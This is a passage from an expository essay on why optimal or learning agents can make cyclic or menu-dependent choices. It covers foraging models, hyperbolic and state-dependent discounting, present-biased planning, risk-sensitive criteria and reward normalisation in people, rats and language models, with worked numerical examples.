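So the animal chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. The first choice depends on the size of the meal, because food is scarce and the animal gives up little by spending time. Over the long run, it gets only about 0.16 units of energy per unit of time. But while C is present, each unit of time is worth nearly 1.5 units of energy. B is still worth stopping for, because it provides 2 per unit of time, but A isn't.

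The same example shows menu dependence. When all three foods are present, the best plan is to eat B and then go back to C, because the two together provide about 30 units of energy in the time it takes to eat A. Adding C makes the animal switch from A to B, even though it doesn't choose C first.

According to a University of Bristol press release, the result depends on current options helping to predict those in the near future, and on at least one option taking a different amount of time to handle. The model needs both conditions. If current options didn't help predict future ones, time would be worth the same in every choice, and the animal could rank foods by b − gT, as the worker ranks jobs. If all foods took equally long to eat, the animal's future prospects would be the same whatever it chose, so it should always take the food with the most energy.

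The press release gives the example of a small property developer who buys, renovates and sells one house at a time. House B may be the better purchase if only A and B are for sale, but adding a third house, C, can make A better because the houses take different amounts of time to renovate.

Cyclic choices can arise in reinforcement learning without anyone designing them. The foraging model is an MDP in which the state is the set of foods present, except that some actions take longer than others. An agent trained to maximise average reward in this model would make the cyclic choices if it learned the optimal policy.

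### Options that matter even though the agent never picks them

The forager's choices don't depend on hunger or fatigue, whereas earlier models did rely on the animal's own condition. Trimmer (2013), in *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity*, uses such a model to examine a predator choosing among herds. The predator hunts herd B when it can choose only between A and B, but hunts A when herd C is also there. This violates regularity, which rules out menu dependence.

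This can be optimal. Suppose a hungry predator has two hunts left before nightfall and needs 3 units of food to survive. Herd A always provides 1 unit. Herd B provides 3 units half the time and otherwise nothing. Herd C provides 2 units nine times out of ten, but only if the predator has already eaten that day, because otherwise it is too weak to catch the animals.

| Herds present | Hunt A first | Hunt B first | Best first hunt |
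|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% chance of survival | 75% | B |
| A, B and C | 90% | 75% | A |

Without C, a predator that starts with A still needs 2 units and has to rely on a single hunt of herd B, while starting with B gives it two attempts. When C is available, the predator can eat a small meal from A and then hunt C with a 90% chance of success. The hungry predator never hunts C, but C's presence still changes its choice between A and B.

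This is the same effect as in the earlier example with two counters, where the agent swapped A for B only because it could then swap B for C. It can occur even when all the options persist, but Trimmer finds that optimal behaviour can violate regularity under a wider range of conditions if they don't always persist.

An observer who doesn't know how hungry the predator is will find its choices especially confusing. If it has already eaten 1 unit, it should hunt C straight away. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* describes an option's value as depending on both the option and the state of the animal choosing it, and points out that this makes empirical tests difficult. State is easier to control in a trained agent, because an experimenter can usually set it before each test. But the experimenter has to know which parts of the state matter.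 A battery level or a count of remaining moves could have the same effect as hunger.

### Has the observer misdescribed the options?

In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), the economist Herbert Gintis says that there is "nothing anomalous or even surprising" about the foraging result, because the animal is choosing among more than three options. "A when C is likely to stay" and "A when there will soon be nothing else" are different options, and a modeller who treats them as the same option creates the inconsistency.

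A forum post about the paper, *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, similarly argues that somebody can prefer A to B when more B is likely to be available later, without preferring A to B in all circumstances. It complains that earlier animal studies reported "irrational choices" without considering this.

Gintis is right about the model. If we describe each option by all the food the animal can expect to get after choosing it, the animal always picks the option with the most food, because it is maximising a rate, and there is no cycle. But an observer usually sees only which foods were present and which one the animal ate. That record doesn't include the probabilities of foods disappearing and reappearing, or the animal's plan to go back to C. The result is a useful warning for this observer. As the press release explains, if fruits take different amounts of time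 to eat, knowing that someone prefers an orange to a banana and a banana to an apple doesn't tell us which they should choose between an orange and an apple.

Trimmer concludes in Nature News that a cycle of choices doesn't prove that a person or animal made a mistake, although both often make mistakes, and a mistake is a very simple explanation for a choice that looks irrational.

An explanation that appeals to the future has to predict new choices, and this one does. Suppose an experimenter raises C's chance of disappearing from 0.01 to 0.5 and gives the animal time to adapt. C is now usually gone after a couple of bites, so the animal should switch from C to A when both are present. Its other two choices should stay the same, which leaves the consistent ranking A, B, C. If the cycle persisted, C's future availability couldn't explain it.

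Tanya Latty, a behavioural ecologist who has found menu dependence in a slime mould's food choices, told Nature News that researchers might be able to run such a test by training animals on foods that differ in how likely they are to disappear and reappear. Without such experiments, the models show only that cyclic choices can be optimal, not that animals make them for that reason. Hummingbirds, honeybees and gray jays have all shown menu dependence, but any of them could be making mistakes.

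Latty also pointed out that animals have evolved to decide whether to eat the food in front of them or keep looking, and that they rarely meet all their options at once, as they do in an experiment that puts two foods side by side. The same could be true of a trained agent. Suppose an agent learns the optimal policy in the foraging model, and an experimenter then tests it in runs that end after one meal. With no future to plan for, the best choice is always the food with the most energy, so the right ranking is A, B, C. But the agent's policy depends only on which foods are present, so it will still choose C over A. Its cycle is now a real mistake, and it loses 18.5 units of energy each time.

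Whether such an agent counts as rational depends on the definition of rationality. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (2017) distinguishes economic rationality, which requires consistent choices, from biological rationality, and discusses species that violate economic rationality, including starlings and amoebas. In the original foraging environment, an agent that always ranked the three foods in the same order would be consistent but would collect less energy. For example, if it always ranked A first, it would spend 20 units of time on A even when C was available, and give up about 7 units of energy each time.

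## Which ways of weighing the future make an agent abandon its own plans?

An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 may make choices that form a cycle when a shortcut brings one prize closer, but it won't abandon a plan to reach a prize unless it learns something new on the way. Under most other ways of discounting, an agent can maximise its return, as judged at each step, and still end up somewhere it never planned to go.

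### Why some plans lapse as time passes

Standard discounting is exponential, so a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 10 at step 5 and 16 at step 8. At step 0 the weights are γ⁵ and γ⁸, and at step 2 they are γ³ and γ⁶. The later weight is γ³ times the earlier one in both cases, because the ratio depends only on the gap between the rewards. The agent therefore waits for the 16 if γ is above about 0.855 and takes the 10 if γ is lower, and its choice doesn't change as the rewards get closer.

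Under hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists and economists often use to model people, the weight is 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how impatient the agent is. With k at 1, the same two rewards compare as follows:

| Time of comparison | Value of 10 at step 5 | Value of 16 at step 8 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 10/6 = 1.67 | 16/9 = 1.78 | 16 |
| Step 1 | 10/5 = 2.00 | 16/8 = 2.00 | tie |
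| Step 2 | 10/4 = 2.50 | 16/7 = 2.29 | 10 |
| Step 5 | 10/1 = 10.00 | 16/4 = 4.00 | 10 |

At step 0 the agent plans to wait for the reward of 16. By step 2 it prefers the reward of 10, and it takes it at step 5. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) calculate in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that the first step of delay halves a reward's weight, while the tenth reduces it by only one eleventh. Three extra steps of delay therefore matter little when both rewards are far away, but a lot when one is immediate.

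The agent no longer has a fixed limit on how many extra steps it will wait for a better prize. If the 10 is b steps away, the agent will wait up to 0.6 × (1 + b) extra steps for the 16. That limit is less than one step if the 10 is available now, but more than twelve if it is 20 steps away.

The reversal disappears if the observer describes each reward by its delay from the present. The agent always prefers "16 in eight steps" to "10 in five steps", and always prefers "10 now" to "16 in three steps". At any one moment it can rank every reward at every delay, so its choices at that moment contain no cycle. But a plan refers to dates, and the agent's ranking of "10 at step 5" and "16 at step 8" changes between step 0 and step 5, even though the outcomes stay the same.

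### The general condition for keeping a plan

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, identify exactly which weights keep an agent from abandoning its own plans. They allow the agent to use a different list of weights at every age, with one weight for each future date. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for the dates still to come, each later list is the first list multiplied by some positive number.

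Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the ranking of plans stays the same. But if the ratio between the weights of two dates changes as the agent ages, the agent can reverse its choice between a reward at one date and a reward at the other. Suppose the rewards are sized so that the agent is indifferent at the start. When the ratio changes, it will prefer one of them. If that reward is made slightly smaller, the agent will prefer the other reward at the start but still switch to this one later.

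The economist Robert Strotz had proved the best-known special case in 1955, in which the weight on a reward depends only on its delay. Two dates that are now n and n + 1 steps away will be n − 1 and n steps away after the next step. To stay consistent, the agent must keep the ratio between their weights the same, so every weight must be the same fraction of the one before it. This is exponential discounting.

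The inconsistency comes from restarting the hyperbolic curve at every step, not from the curve itself. If the agent gives each step a weight of 1/(1 + t) at the start and keeps those weights, the reward of 10 at step 5 is worth 1.67 and the reward of 16 at step 8 is worth 1.78 for the whole run, so the agent waits for the 16.

An agent that counts all rewards up to a fixed date equally is also consistent, but one that always looks the same number of steps ahead is not. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of an agent that counts only the current step and the next one. It can stop and collect a reward at any step, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3, then to 3/4 and so on. At each step the agent plans to collect the larger reward at the next step, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 waits twice and collects 3/4.

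Programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead discount in this way. Lattimore and Hutter note that serious failures nevertheless seem rare, presumably because few games have such a reward structure. They also prove that small departures from consistency cause little loss. The loss, measured by the agent's starting weights, is at most roughly the sum of the differences between the lists of weights it uses along the way, so rounding errors in a discount factor can't cause a disaster.

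### Which policy is optimal when preferences shift?

An optimal policy is usually defined as one that gets the highest return from every state. This definition is ambiguous if the agent ranks the same plans differently at different times. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the problem with a small MDP about a gym.

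The agent can buy a membership, with a reward of −1, or go home, with a reward of 0. If it buys the membership, it can then exercise, with a reward of −16, or go home, with a reward of 0. If it exercises, it gets the benefits at the next step, with a reward of 30. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). Before buying, it values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once it has the membership, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

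Skalse and Abate define three kinds of policy, each of which is a reasonable reading of "optimal":

| Policy | How it treats its future choices | What it does | Return, as valued at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | ignores that its preferences will change | buys, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | predicts what it will actually do later | goes home at once | 0 |
| Resolute | binds itself to its first ranking | buys, then exercises | 1 |

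Under exponential discounting, all three agents behave the same way. Under other kinds of discounting, only the naive agent abandons its plan. The sophisticated agent never makes a plan it won't keep, but it has to give up the outcome it most prefers.

An agent can't always decide what to do by predicting its own behaviour, because more than one prediction can be self-fulfilling. In the example of the growing reward, a sophisticated agent may collect 1/2 immediately because it expects to pass up the next chance, or it may wait because it expects to collect 2/3 at the next step. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game and find that both policies are equilibria. They consider this another reason to avoid inconsistent discounting.

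A resolute agent may need to keep track of time, because the best action in a given state, by the ranking it made at the start of a run, may depend on when it reaches that state. Moghimi and colleagues criticise a 2019 deep reinforcement learning agent by Fedus and colleagues for discounting hyperbolically but choosing its actions without regard to the time. The version by Moghimi and colleagues includes the time in the policy, and it performed better on Atari video games.

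An observer can sometimes tell these agents apart by their routes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, simulate people looking for somewhere to eat on a grid. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, but it passes a doughnut shop and she goes in. Another branch of the shop was closer to her starting point, so her route is evidence that she had been heading for the cafe. Beth, who is sophisticated, avoids the doughnut shop by taking a longer path to the cafe.

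In the program, the two agents differ only in how they simulate their later choices. The naive agent assumes it will keep measuring delays from the present, while the sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero for each later choice, as it will when it actually makes that choice.

Counting choices can therefore give the wrong ranking. Evans and colleagues ran their inference program on three outings in which an agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once. The program, which allowed for time inconsistency, gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. A version that didn't allow for it inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated one of the outings as noise.

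Skalse and Abate study noisy versions of the three policies. They prove that, in nearly every environment, a given reward function has an alternative that produces exactly the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The only exceptions are cases where both kinds of discounting reduce value equally over the first step of delay. Even with unlimited data, an observer who learns a reward function from a hyperbolic agent and gives it to an exponential one could therefore get a different plan from the one that is optimal under the true rewards.

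Potential-based shaping is also harder to use with these agents. It is harmless under exponential discounting because the intermediate potentials cancel. With other weights, a potential added at one step and subtracted at the next leaves a remainder unless the second weight is γ times the first. Skalse and Abate show that shaping rewards with the right effect still exist when runs have a limited length, but the designer has to compute them by working backwards through the whole environment.

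### Discounts that depend on the state

Exponential discounting is the only consistent kind if the weight on a future reward depends only on its delay. Pitis showed in 2019 that other kinds can also be consistent if the discount can depend on the agent's state and action.

In Pitis's example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path forever has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100, and Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes that include jumps. No MDP with three states and a fixed discount factor γ can represent all these utilities. If γ is 0.9 and the rewards fit the best routes, the high path has a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

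Suppose that jumping now from the middle path is worth 80, and walking one more step before jumping is worth 70. The reward r for that extra step must satisfy r + 0.9 × 80 = 70, so r is −2. An agent that stays on the middle path forever gets −2 at every step, for a discounted total of −20. If the two values for the high path are 70 and 60, its reward per step is −3 and staying there forever is worth −30.

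A separate discount for each path solves the problem. On the middle path, a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875 give 0.875 × 80 = 70 for jumping one step later and 0 for never jumping. On the high path, a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 give 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 and 25 + 0.5 × 50 = 50 for the same two choices, as required.

Pitis derives this form of discounting from axioms like those behind the reward hypothesis, together with dynamic consistency. The agent's utility functions just before and just after an action must then rank all gambles over continuations in the same order, so they can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. The constant is the reward for the action, and the multiplier is its discount:

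U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × the expected value of U(s′, Π)

where Π is whatever the agent does after taking action a in state s. The discount Γ can even be above 1 for some actions, as long as the distant future eventually stops mattering.

These agents keep their plans for the same reason an exponential agent does. The weight of a future reward is the product of the discounts along the way to it. After taking an action, the agent drops that action's discount from every product, which rescales all the remaining plans equally.

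An observer who sees only optimal behaviour can't detect such discounts. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1 there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policy and the same optimal values. On the cliff, an agent with fixed discounting and the fitted rewards would jump at the right time. But if it couldn't jump and had to choose between the high and middle paths, it would take the middle one, contrary to the utilities it was meant to represent.

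### The Procrastinator's Peril

Time inconsistency can also arise when every objective is consistent on its own. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, considers an agent that can work or play each day. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

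| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. Today, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Seen from today, play tomorrow is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while work tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. But the next day, the agent does the same calculation from the start and plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

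Each objective alone satisfies the condition for consistency, because a day's delay multiplies all its weights by the same number. That number is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, so the sum of the two objectives doesn't satisfy the condition.

Pitis proves that changing how the objectives are combined can't fix this. If the objectives can have different discount factors, no method of combining them meets all of these requirements: each objective and the combination satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency; the combination is indifferent between two options whenever every objective is; every objective has some influence; and the method works for any set of objectives.

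A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the individual values, with fixed weights. When two options are equally good under the first objective, only the second objective affects the choice, so the combined value must discount the future as the second objective does. The same argument with the objectives swapped shows that it must also discount as the first does. Both can be true only if the two discount factors are equal.

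The agent can stick to its plans if the weights depend on history. After every step, it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. In the example, the weights start at 1 and 1, and after one day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Play is then worth 0.25 and work 0.27, so the agent works as planned, and play loses more value relative to work each day after that. The reward for playing now depends on how long the agent has been running, so it isn't Markov in the original state. Adding one number per objective to the state makes it Markov again, and this takes much less memory than storing the whole history.

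This makes the agent resolute, but the preferences it had on the first day then determine what it does forever, even if the people it serves change their priorities. Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting, in which the influence of old preferences gradually fades. Judged by the first day's preferences, little is lost, because those preferences give the distant future little weight. By that standard, playing once and then working for 30 days is already better than working forever, whatever happens next.

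### Deadlines and bonuses for a present-biased planner

If the designer can't change how an agent discounts, changing the environment may still help. In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren (2014) study agents that give full weight to the present and the same smaller weight β to everything later. They represent a task as a graph in which each step has a cost. The agents are naive, meaning they expect to follow their current plan, but they replan at every node.

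One of their examples is a student on a three-week course who has to finish two projects. A week costs 1 with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both. Completing the course earns 16, and β is 1/2, so the reward feels like 8 while the student is still working. The student does neither project for two weeks, intending to do both in the third. In the third week, the cost of 9 is immediate and exceeds the discounted reward of 8, so the student drops out.

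The instructor can prevent this by requiring the first project by the end of week two, which removes the node where the student has done nothing for two weeks. In week two, doing one project now and one later feels to the student like 4 + 4/2 = 6, which is less than 8. In week three, the remaining project costs 4, and the student finishes. Removing options like this never helps an agent with consistent preferences, because it could have ignored them.

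An intermediate reward can also keep the student on schedule. Without the deadline, the student delays in the second week because doing nothing now and both projects later feels like 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, compared with 6 for starting now. A bonus of 1.5 for having finished exactly one project by the end of that week feels like 0.75, which lowers the 6 to 5.25, so the student starts on time. The instructor could raise the final reward instead, but would have to add 2. Incremental rewards can also make a consistent agent reverse its choices.

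Without such help, delay can waste a lot of effort. Suppose finishing a task takes 1 unit of effort today and the effort required rises by half every day, while waiting takes none. With β at 1/2, finishing tomorrow always feels like 0.75 times the effort of finishing today, so the agent keeps putting the task off. After ten days, finishing takes about 58 units. Kleinberg and Oren prove that any large graph in which present bias wastes this much effort must contain a large copy of the same structure.

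Finding changes that get the agent to its goal is difficult in general. In one of Kleinberg and Oren's graphs, the agent reaches the goal only because it wrongly expects to take a path that it later rejects, and deleting any part of the graph makes it fail. They compare this to somebody who takes up the violin hoping to become a concert soloist and ends up enjoying it as an amateur. *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (2016) proves that deciding whether any set of deletions will work is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently on every large graph. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) shows that finding the set of intermediate rewards with the smallest total is also computationally hard.

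### Risk can have the same effect

Exponential discounting guarantees stable plans only if the agent maximises an expected sum of rewards. A risk-averse agent can abandon its plans even with a fixed discount factor.

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) describes an agent that chooses between two gambles in every round. The risky gamble gives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability. The safer one gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. Each round counts a quarter as much as the one before. The agent judges its total discounted reward G by −ln E[e⁻ᴳ], which penalises uncertainty heavily when the stakes are large and hardly at all when they are small.

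In the first round, the risky gamble is worth about 0.68 by this measure and the safer one about 1.10. Seen from the start, the second round's stakes are discounted to a quarter of their size, so risk matters less and the risky gamble's higher average makes it worth more, 0.38 compared with 0.32. The best plan is therefore to choose the safer gamble once and the risky one in every later round. But if the agent replans when the second round arrives, that round's stakes are no longer discounted, so it chooses the safer gamble again. The same happens in every later round.

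The plan becomes consistent if the state includes how much discounting has already happened, which works like the resolute agent's clock. Alternatively, the designer can apply the risk measure anew at each step, to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The best policy is then to play safe in every round, and the agent plans to do so from the start.

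## What happens when reward is scaled to its context?

So far, a prize has earned the same reward wherever the agent found it. Some learning systems instead adjust each reward to the other rewards available. This can help an agent learn when the stakes are small, because a difference of one cent can produce as strong a signal as a difference of one euro. But it can also give the agent preferences that contradict the original rewards, and if the reward has several components, it can make the agent choose in a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

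### Learning which prize was better, but not how good it was

Suppose an agent learns in two rooms. One offers prizes worth 10 and 6, and the other offers prizes worth 3 and 1. Reference-point centring subtracts the room's average reward from each reward. Range normalisation measures where a reward R lies between the lowest and highest rewards in the room:

(R − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Divisive normalisation divides R by the sum of the rewards in the room. The three rules give the agent these numbers to learn from:

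| Prize | Room | Centred | Range-normalised | Divided by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | first | +2 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 6 | first | −2 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 3 | second | +1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | second | −1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Under each rule, the agent learns to take the better prize in both rooms. But if an experimenter later offers it the 6 and the 3, it takes the 3. With range normalisation, for example, it has stored 0 for the 6 and 1 for the 3. Centring also makes it prefer the 1 to the 6, and division makes it prefer the 3 to the 10.

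These choices contain no cycle, because the agent has stored a single number for each prize. An observer who sees only the choices will find a consistent ranking and infer the wrong rewards from it. The agent also chooses optimally in every situation it trained on, since it never had to choose between the 6 and the 3 during training.

A learner can also mix the two kinds of reward, giving weight ω to the scaled reward and 1 − ω to the original one. If the original rewards are put on a scale from 0 for the worst of the four prizes to 1 for the best, the 6 is worth 0.56(1 − ω) and the 3 is worth 0.22(1 − ω) + ω. The agent prefers the 3 whenever ω is above a quarter, so even a small weight on the scaled reward can reverse the order.

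### Relative rewards in people

People make the same kind of mistake. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018), 60 people learned about eight symbols in four fixed pairs. Choices in two pairs could win money and choices in the other two could lose it, with €1 at stake in one pair of each type and 10 cents in the other. One symbol in each pair gave the better result 75% of the time, and the other 25%. After 20 choices from each pair, people chose a symbol from each of the 28 possible pairs, without learning the results.

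People won 7.5 cents on average from the better 10-cent symbol and 25 cents from the worse €1 symbol. But in the final test, they chose the better 10-cent symbol in 71% of the choices that included it, and the worse €1 symbol in only 41%. They also preferred the 10-cent symbol when the two appeared together. They even preferred a symbol that lost them 2.5 cents on average to one that won them 2.5 cents, if the losing symbol had been the better of its pair and the winning symbol the worse of its pair.

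To explain this, Bavard and colleagues used a rule that combines centring with scaling:

relative reward = R/|V| + max(0, −V/|V|)

where V is the first non-zero result the person saw in that pair. In a winning pair, a win counts as 1 and getting nothing counts as 0. In a losing pair, getting nothing counts as 1 and a loss counts as 0. An avoided loss therefore has the same relative reward as a win.

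A mixture of relative and original rewards fitted people's choices best. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, it scored 289, compared with 314 for relative rewards alone and 315 for original rewards alone. The average ω was about 0.5 overall, 0.34 among the 20 people in the first experiment and 0.58 among the 40 in the second. On half the trials in the second experiment, people also saw what the other symbol would have paid. People with a higher ω did better on the 10-cent pairs during learning but worse in the final test.

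A model that stored the original rewards and scaled them only when choosing fitted the data worse. It can't explain why the symbol that another was originally paired with still affects choices after the two are separated.

In *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, Bavard and Palminteri (2023) ran eight experiments with 500 people in total to test which scaling rule people use. The options came in groups of two or three. Division scales an option worth 86 points to 0.86 when it appears with one worth 14, and to 0.57 when an option worth 50 is added. Range normalisation scales it to 1 in both cases. In the final test, people chose the best option from a group of three at least as often as the best from a group of two, which is evidence against division.

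Range normalisation also predicted the final choices better than division did, with settings fitted only to the learning phase. But people valued middle options less than range normalisation implies. Raising each normalised reward to a power of about 3 improved the fit. This changes the value of a reward halfway up the range from 0.5 to about 0.13. Because people gave middle options such low values, they chose an option worth 50 less often if they had learned about it alongside options worth 14 and 86 than if it had been the best in its group.

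*Humans and Rats* (2026), a summary from INCIA, a research institute in Bordeaux, describes experiments that found relative valuation in both humans and rats.

### Repetition as a rival explanation

People choose the better option in a pair more often, so they may come to favour it out of habit. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) tested this explanation in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, using nine new tasks and six published datasets, covering about 700 people. In their model, a person learns the unscaled rewards but also has a repetition bias for each option. The bias moves a fraction of the way towards 1 when the person chooses that option and towards 0 when they choose another option in its group. The person chooses according to the sum of each option's learned value and its bias.

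In one task, two options each gave a reward 70% of the time. One was paired with an option that gave a reward 50% of the time, and the other with a much worse option. When choosing between the two 70% options, 73% of people preferred the one from the pair with the much worse option, as relative valuation predicts. In another task, Wagner and colleagues showed people a pair with reward chances of 70% and 50% fifty times, and a pair with chances of 70% and 40% only thirty times. Only 29% of people chose the 70% option from the second pair, although relative valuation predicts a preference for it. Most preferred the other 70% option, which they had chosen more often.

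The repetition model fitted best in most of the datasets, including those from both of Bavard's studies. In one of two exceptions among the new tasks, a relative-value model fitted better overall, but it wrongly predicted that people would be indifferent between options that paid out 76% and 60% of the time. In fact, 83% of people chose the 76% option.

Repetition may be only part of the explanation. In *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning*, Barakchian, Vahabie and Nili Ahmadabadi (2022) gave people two options that each paid 64 points on average. One was paired with an option that paid 54 on average, and the other with an option that paid 44. About two thirds of people preferred the 64-point option with the worse partner, and a preference remained after the researchers controlled for how often people had chosen each option. The evidence was weaker when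 the analysis included repeated choices as well as the first. Barakchian and colleagues suggest that a good result raises the value a person assigns to the chosen option and lowers the value they assign to its partner, even if they never see what the partner would have paid.

In all these explanations, each option has a single number by the end of learning. They therefore predict mistaken but consistent rankings, with no cycles in the final test except those caused by random errors.

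### Relative value in language models

Language models can show the same bias when they learn from results listed in a prompt. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, described eight slot machines in four pairs, with average payouts from $15 to $36. GPT-4 Turbo tended to choose a machine that was the better of its pair over one that was the worse of its pair, even if the second paid $3 more. The bias grew when the prompt stated the difference between the payouts in each round. With those prompts, Llama 2 chose a $33 machine over an $18 one in only 6 of 30 runs.

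The bias disappeared when the prompt asked the models to estimate each machine's payout before choosing. The original payouts were still in the prompt, so the models could go back to them. An agent that has stored only scaled rewards can't do this.

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025), in *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, extended this work to five tasks and four models, with 1,200 runs. Prompts with explicit comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 75% to 82% but lowered it in the final test from 77% to 73%. A mixture of relative and absolute rewards described the models' choices well, as it had people's.

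Those experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024. The way outcomes are presented still affects how newer models value them, according to *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026). When models rated outcomes one at a time, each extra unit of gain or loss mattered less than the one before, and gains counted for more than losses of the same size. When they rated outcomes side by side, the ratings were closer to linear. When they made actual choices, the extra weight on gains largely disappeared.

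Repetition could also play a part. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models chose repeatedly between two options, X and Y, that gave rewards equally often. They almost always started with X, and early rewards made them more likely to stay with it.

None of these studies of language models tests for cycles. The 2024 and 2025 experiments compare choices with expected payouts. Since their final tests include every pair of options, the same data could show whether any three choices form a cycle.

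### A cycle caused by a short memory

A learner can choose in a cycle even if nobody scales its rewards. Perepelitsa (2019), in *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory*, studies a learner that remembers only its most recent reward. Each option has a fixed starting strength equal to its average reward. After each choice, the learner adds the reward it just received to the chosen option's starting strength and resets every other option to its own starting strength. It then picks an option with probability proportional to exp(strength/τ), where the constant τ sets how random the choices are.

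An option counts as preferred if the learner chooses it more than half the time in the long run. With two options, this is the one that the learner is less likely to leave after choosing it. Perepelitsa proves that these preferences can form a cycle. The following options, with the constant set to 1, provide an example:

- The **sure thing** always pays 1.
- The **coin flip** pays 10 or −10 with equal probability, for an average of 0.
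- The **long shot** pays 40 one time in five and −5 otherwise, for an average of 4.

| Options | Chance of leaving the first | Chance of leaving the second | Preferred option and how often it is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing or coin flip | 12% | 50% | sure thing, 81% |
| Coin flip or long shot | 50% | 58% | coin flip, 54% |
| Long shot or sure thing | 70% | 88% | long shot, 56% |

The long shot has the highest average reward, but it usually gives a reward of −5, and the learner often leaves it right afterwards. Its rare win of 40 keeps the learner there no better than a win of 10 would, because the learner is almost certain to stay after either. The learner favors the long shot over the sure thing because the sure thing has a strength of only 2, even after adding its reward of 1, while the long shot starts with a strength of 4.

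When all three options are available, the learner chooses the long shot about 49% of the time, the sure thing 30% and the coin flip 20%. Without the sure thing, it chooses the coin flip more often than the long shot, so its preference between those two also depends on which other options are available.

The cycle disappears if the learner has a long enough memory. Its average of past rewards for each option then stabilizes, so each option has a nearly constant strength. In this example, the learner would rank the long shot first, the sure thing second and the coin flip third. An experimenter can therefore test this explanation by changing how much the learner remembers while keeping the rewards the same.

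This could matter for language models that learn from a list of results. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that models relied heavily on the latest results and rarely used payoffs from more than a few rounds earlier. The models resemble Perepelitsa's learner in this respect, but the finding doesn't show that their choices cycle.

### Scaling several rewards separately

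Scaling within a menu can change which option is best only when there are several rewards. Suppose a cleaning robot receives separate rewards for speed, thoroughness and quietness. It has three routines, with rewards of (3, 2, 1) for A, (2, 1, 3) for B and (1, 3, 2.5) for C. The unscaled totals are 6, 6 and 6.5, so C is best.

Suppose only two routines are available at a time, and the designer range-normalises each component within that pair before adding the components up. The better routine on each component gets 1 and the other gets 0, however large the difference. The routine that is better on more components therefore gets the higher total, as in a majority vote.

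| Available routines | Speed | Thoroughness | Quietness | Plain totals | Scaled totals | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 3 vs 2 | 2 vs 1 | 1 vs 3 | 6 vs 6 | 2 vs 1 | A |
| B or C | 2 vs 1 | 1 vs 3 | 3 vs 2.5 | 6 vs 6.5 | 2 vs 1 | B |
| C or A | 1 vs 3 | 3 vs 2 | 2.5 vs 1 | 6.5 vs 6 | 2 vs 1 | C |

A robot that maximises the scaled total chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. This cycle arises because scaling changes how much one component is worth relative to another, whereas the forager's cycle depends on what will be available later. In the choice between B and C, B's advantage of 0.5 in quietness counts as much as C's advantage of 2 in thoroughness. Majority votes among human raters can produce cycles in the same way.

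If all three routines are available, the scaled totals are 1.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 1.75 for C, so the robot chooses C. Removing A then makes it switch from C to B.

The cycle disappears if the outcome description includes the alternative, because "A instead of B" and "A instead of C" then count as different outcomes. But the designer presumably wanted a robot that cleans well, whichever other routine it could have used. A simple fix is to calculate each component's range once, over all the routines, and use it for every menu. Each routine then has a fixed total, and C's is the highest. Giving one component more weight than the other two combined also prevents a cycle, but then the other two matter only when routines tie on that component.

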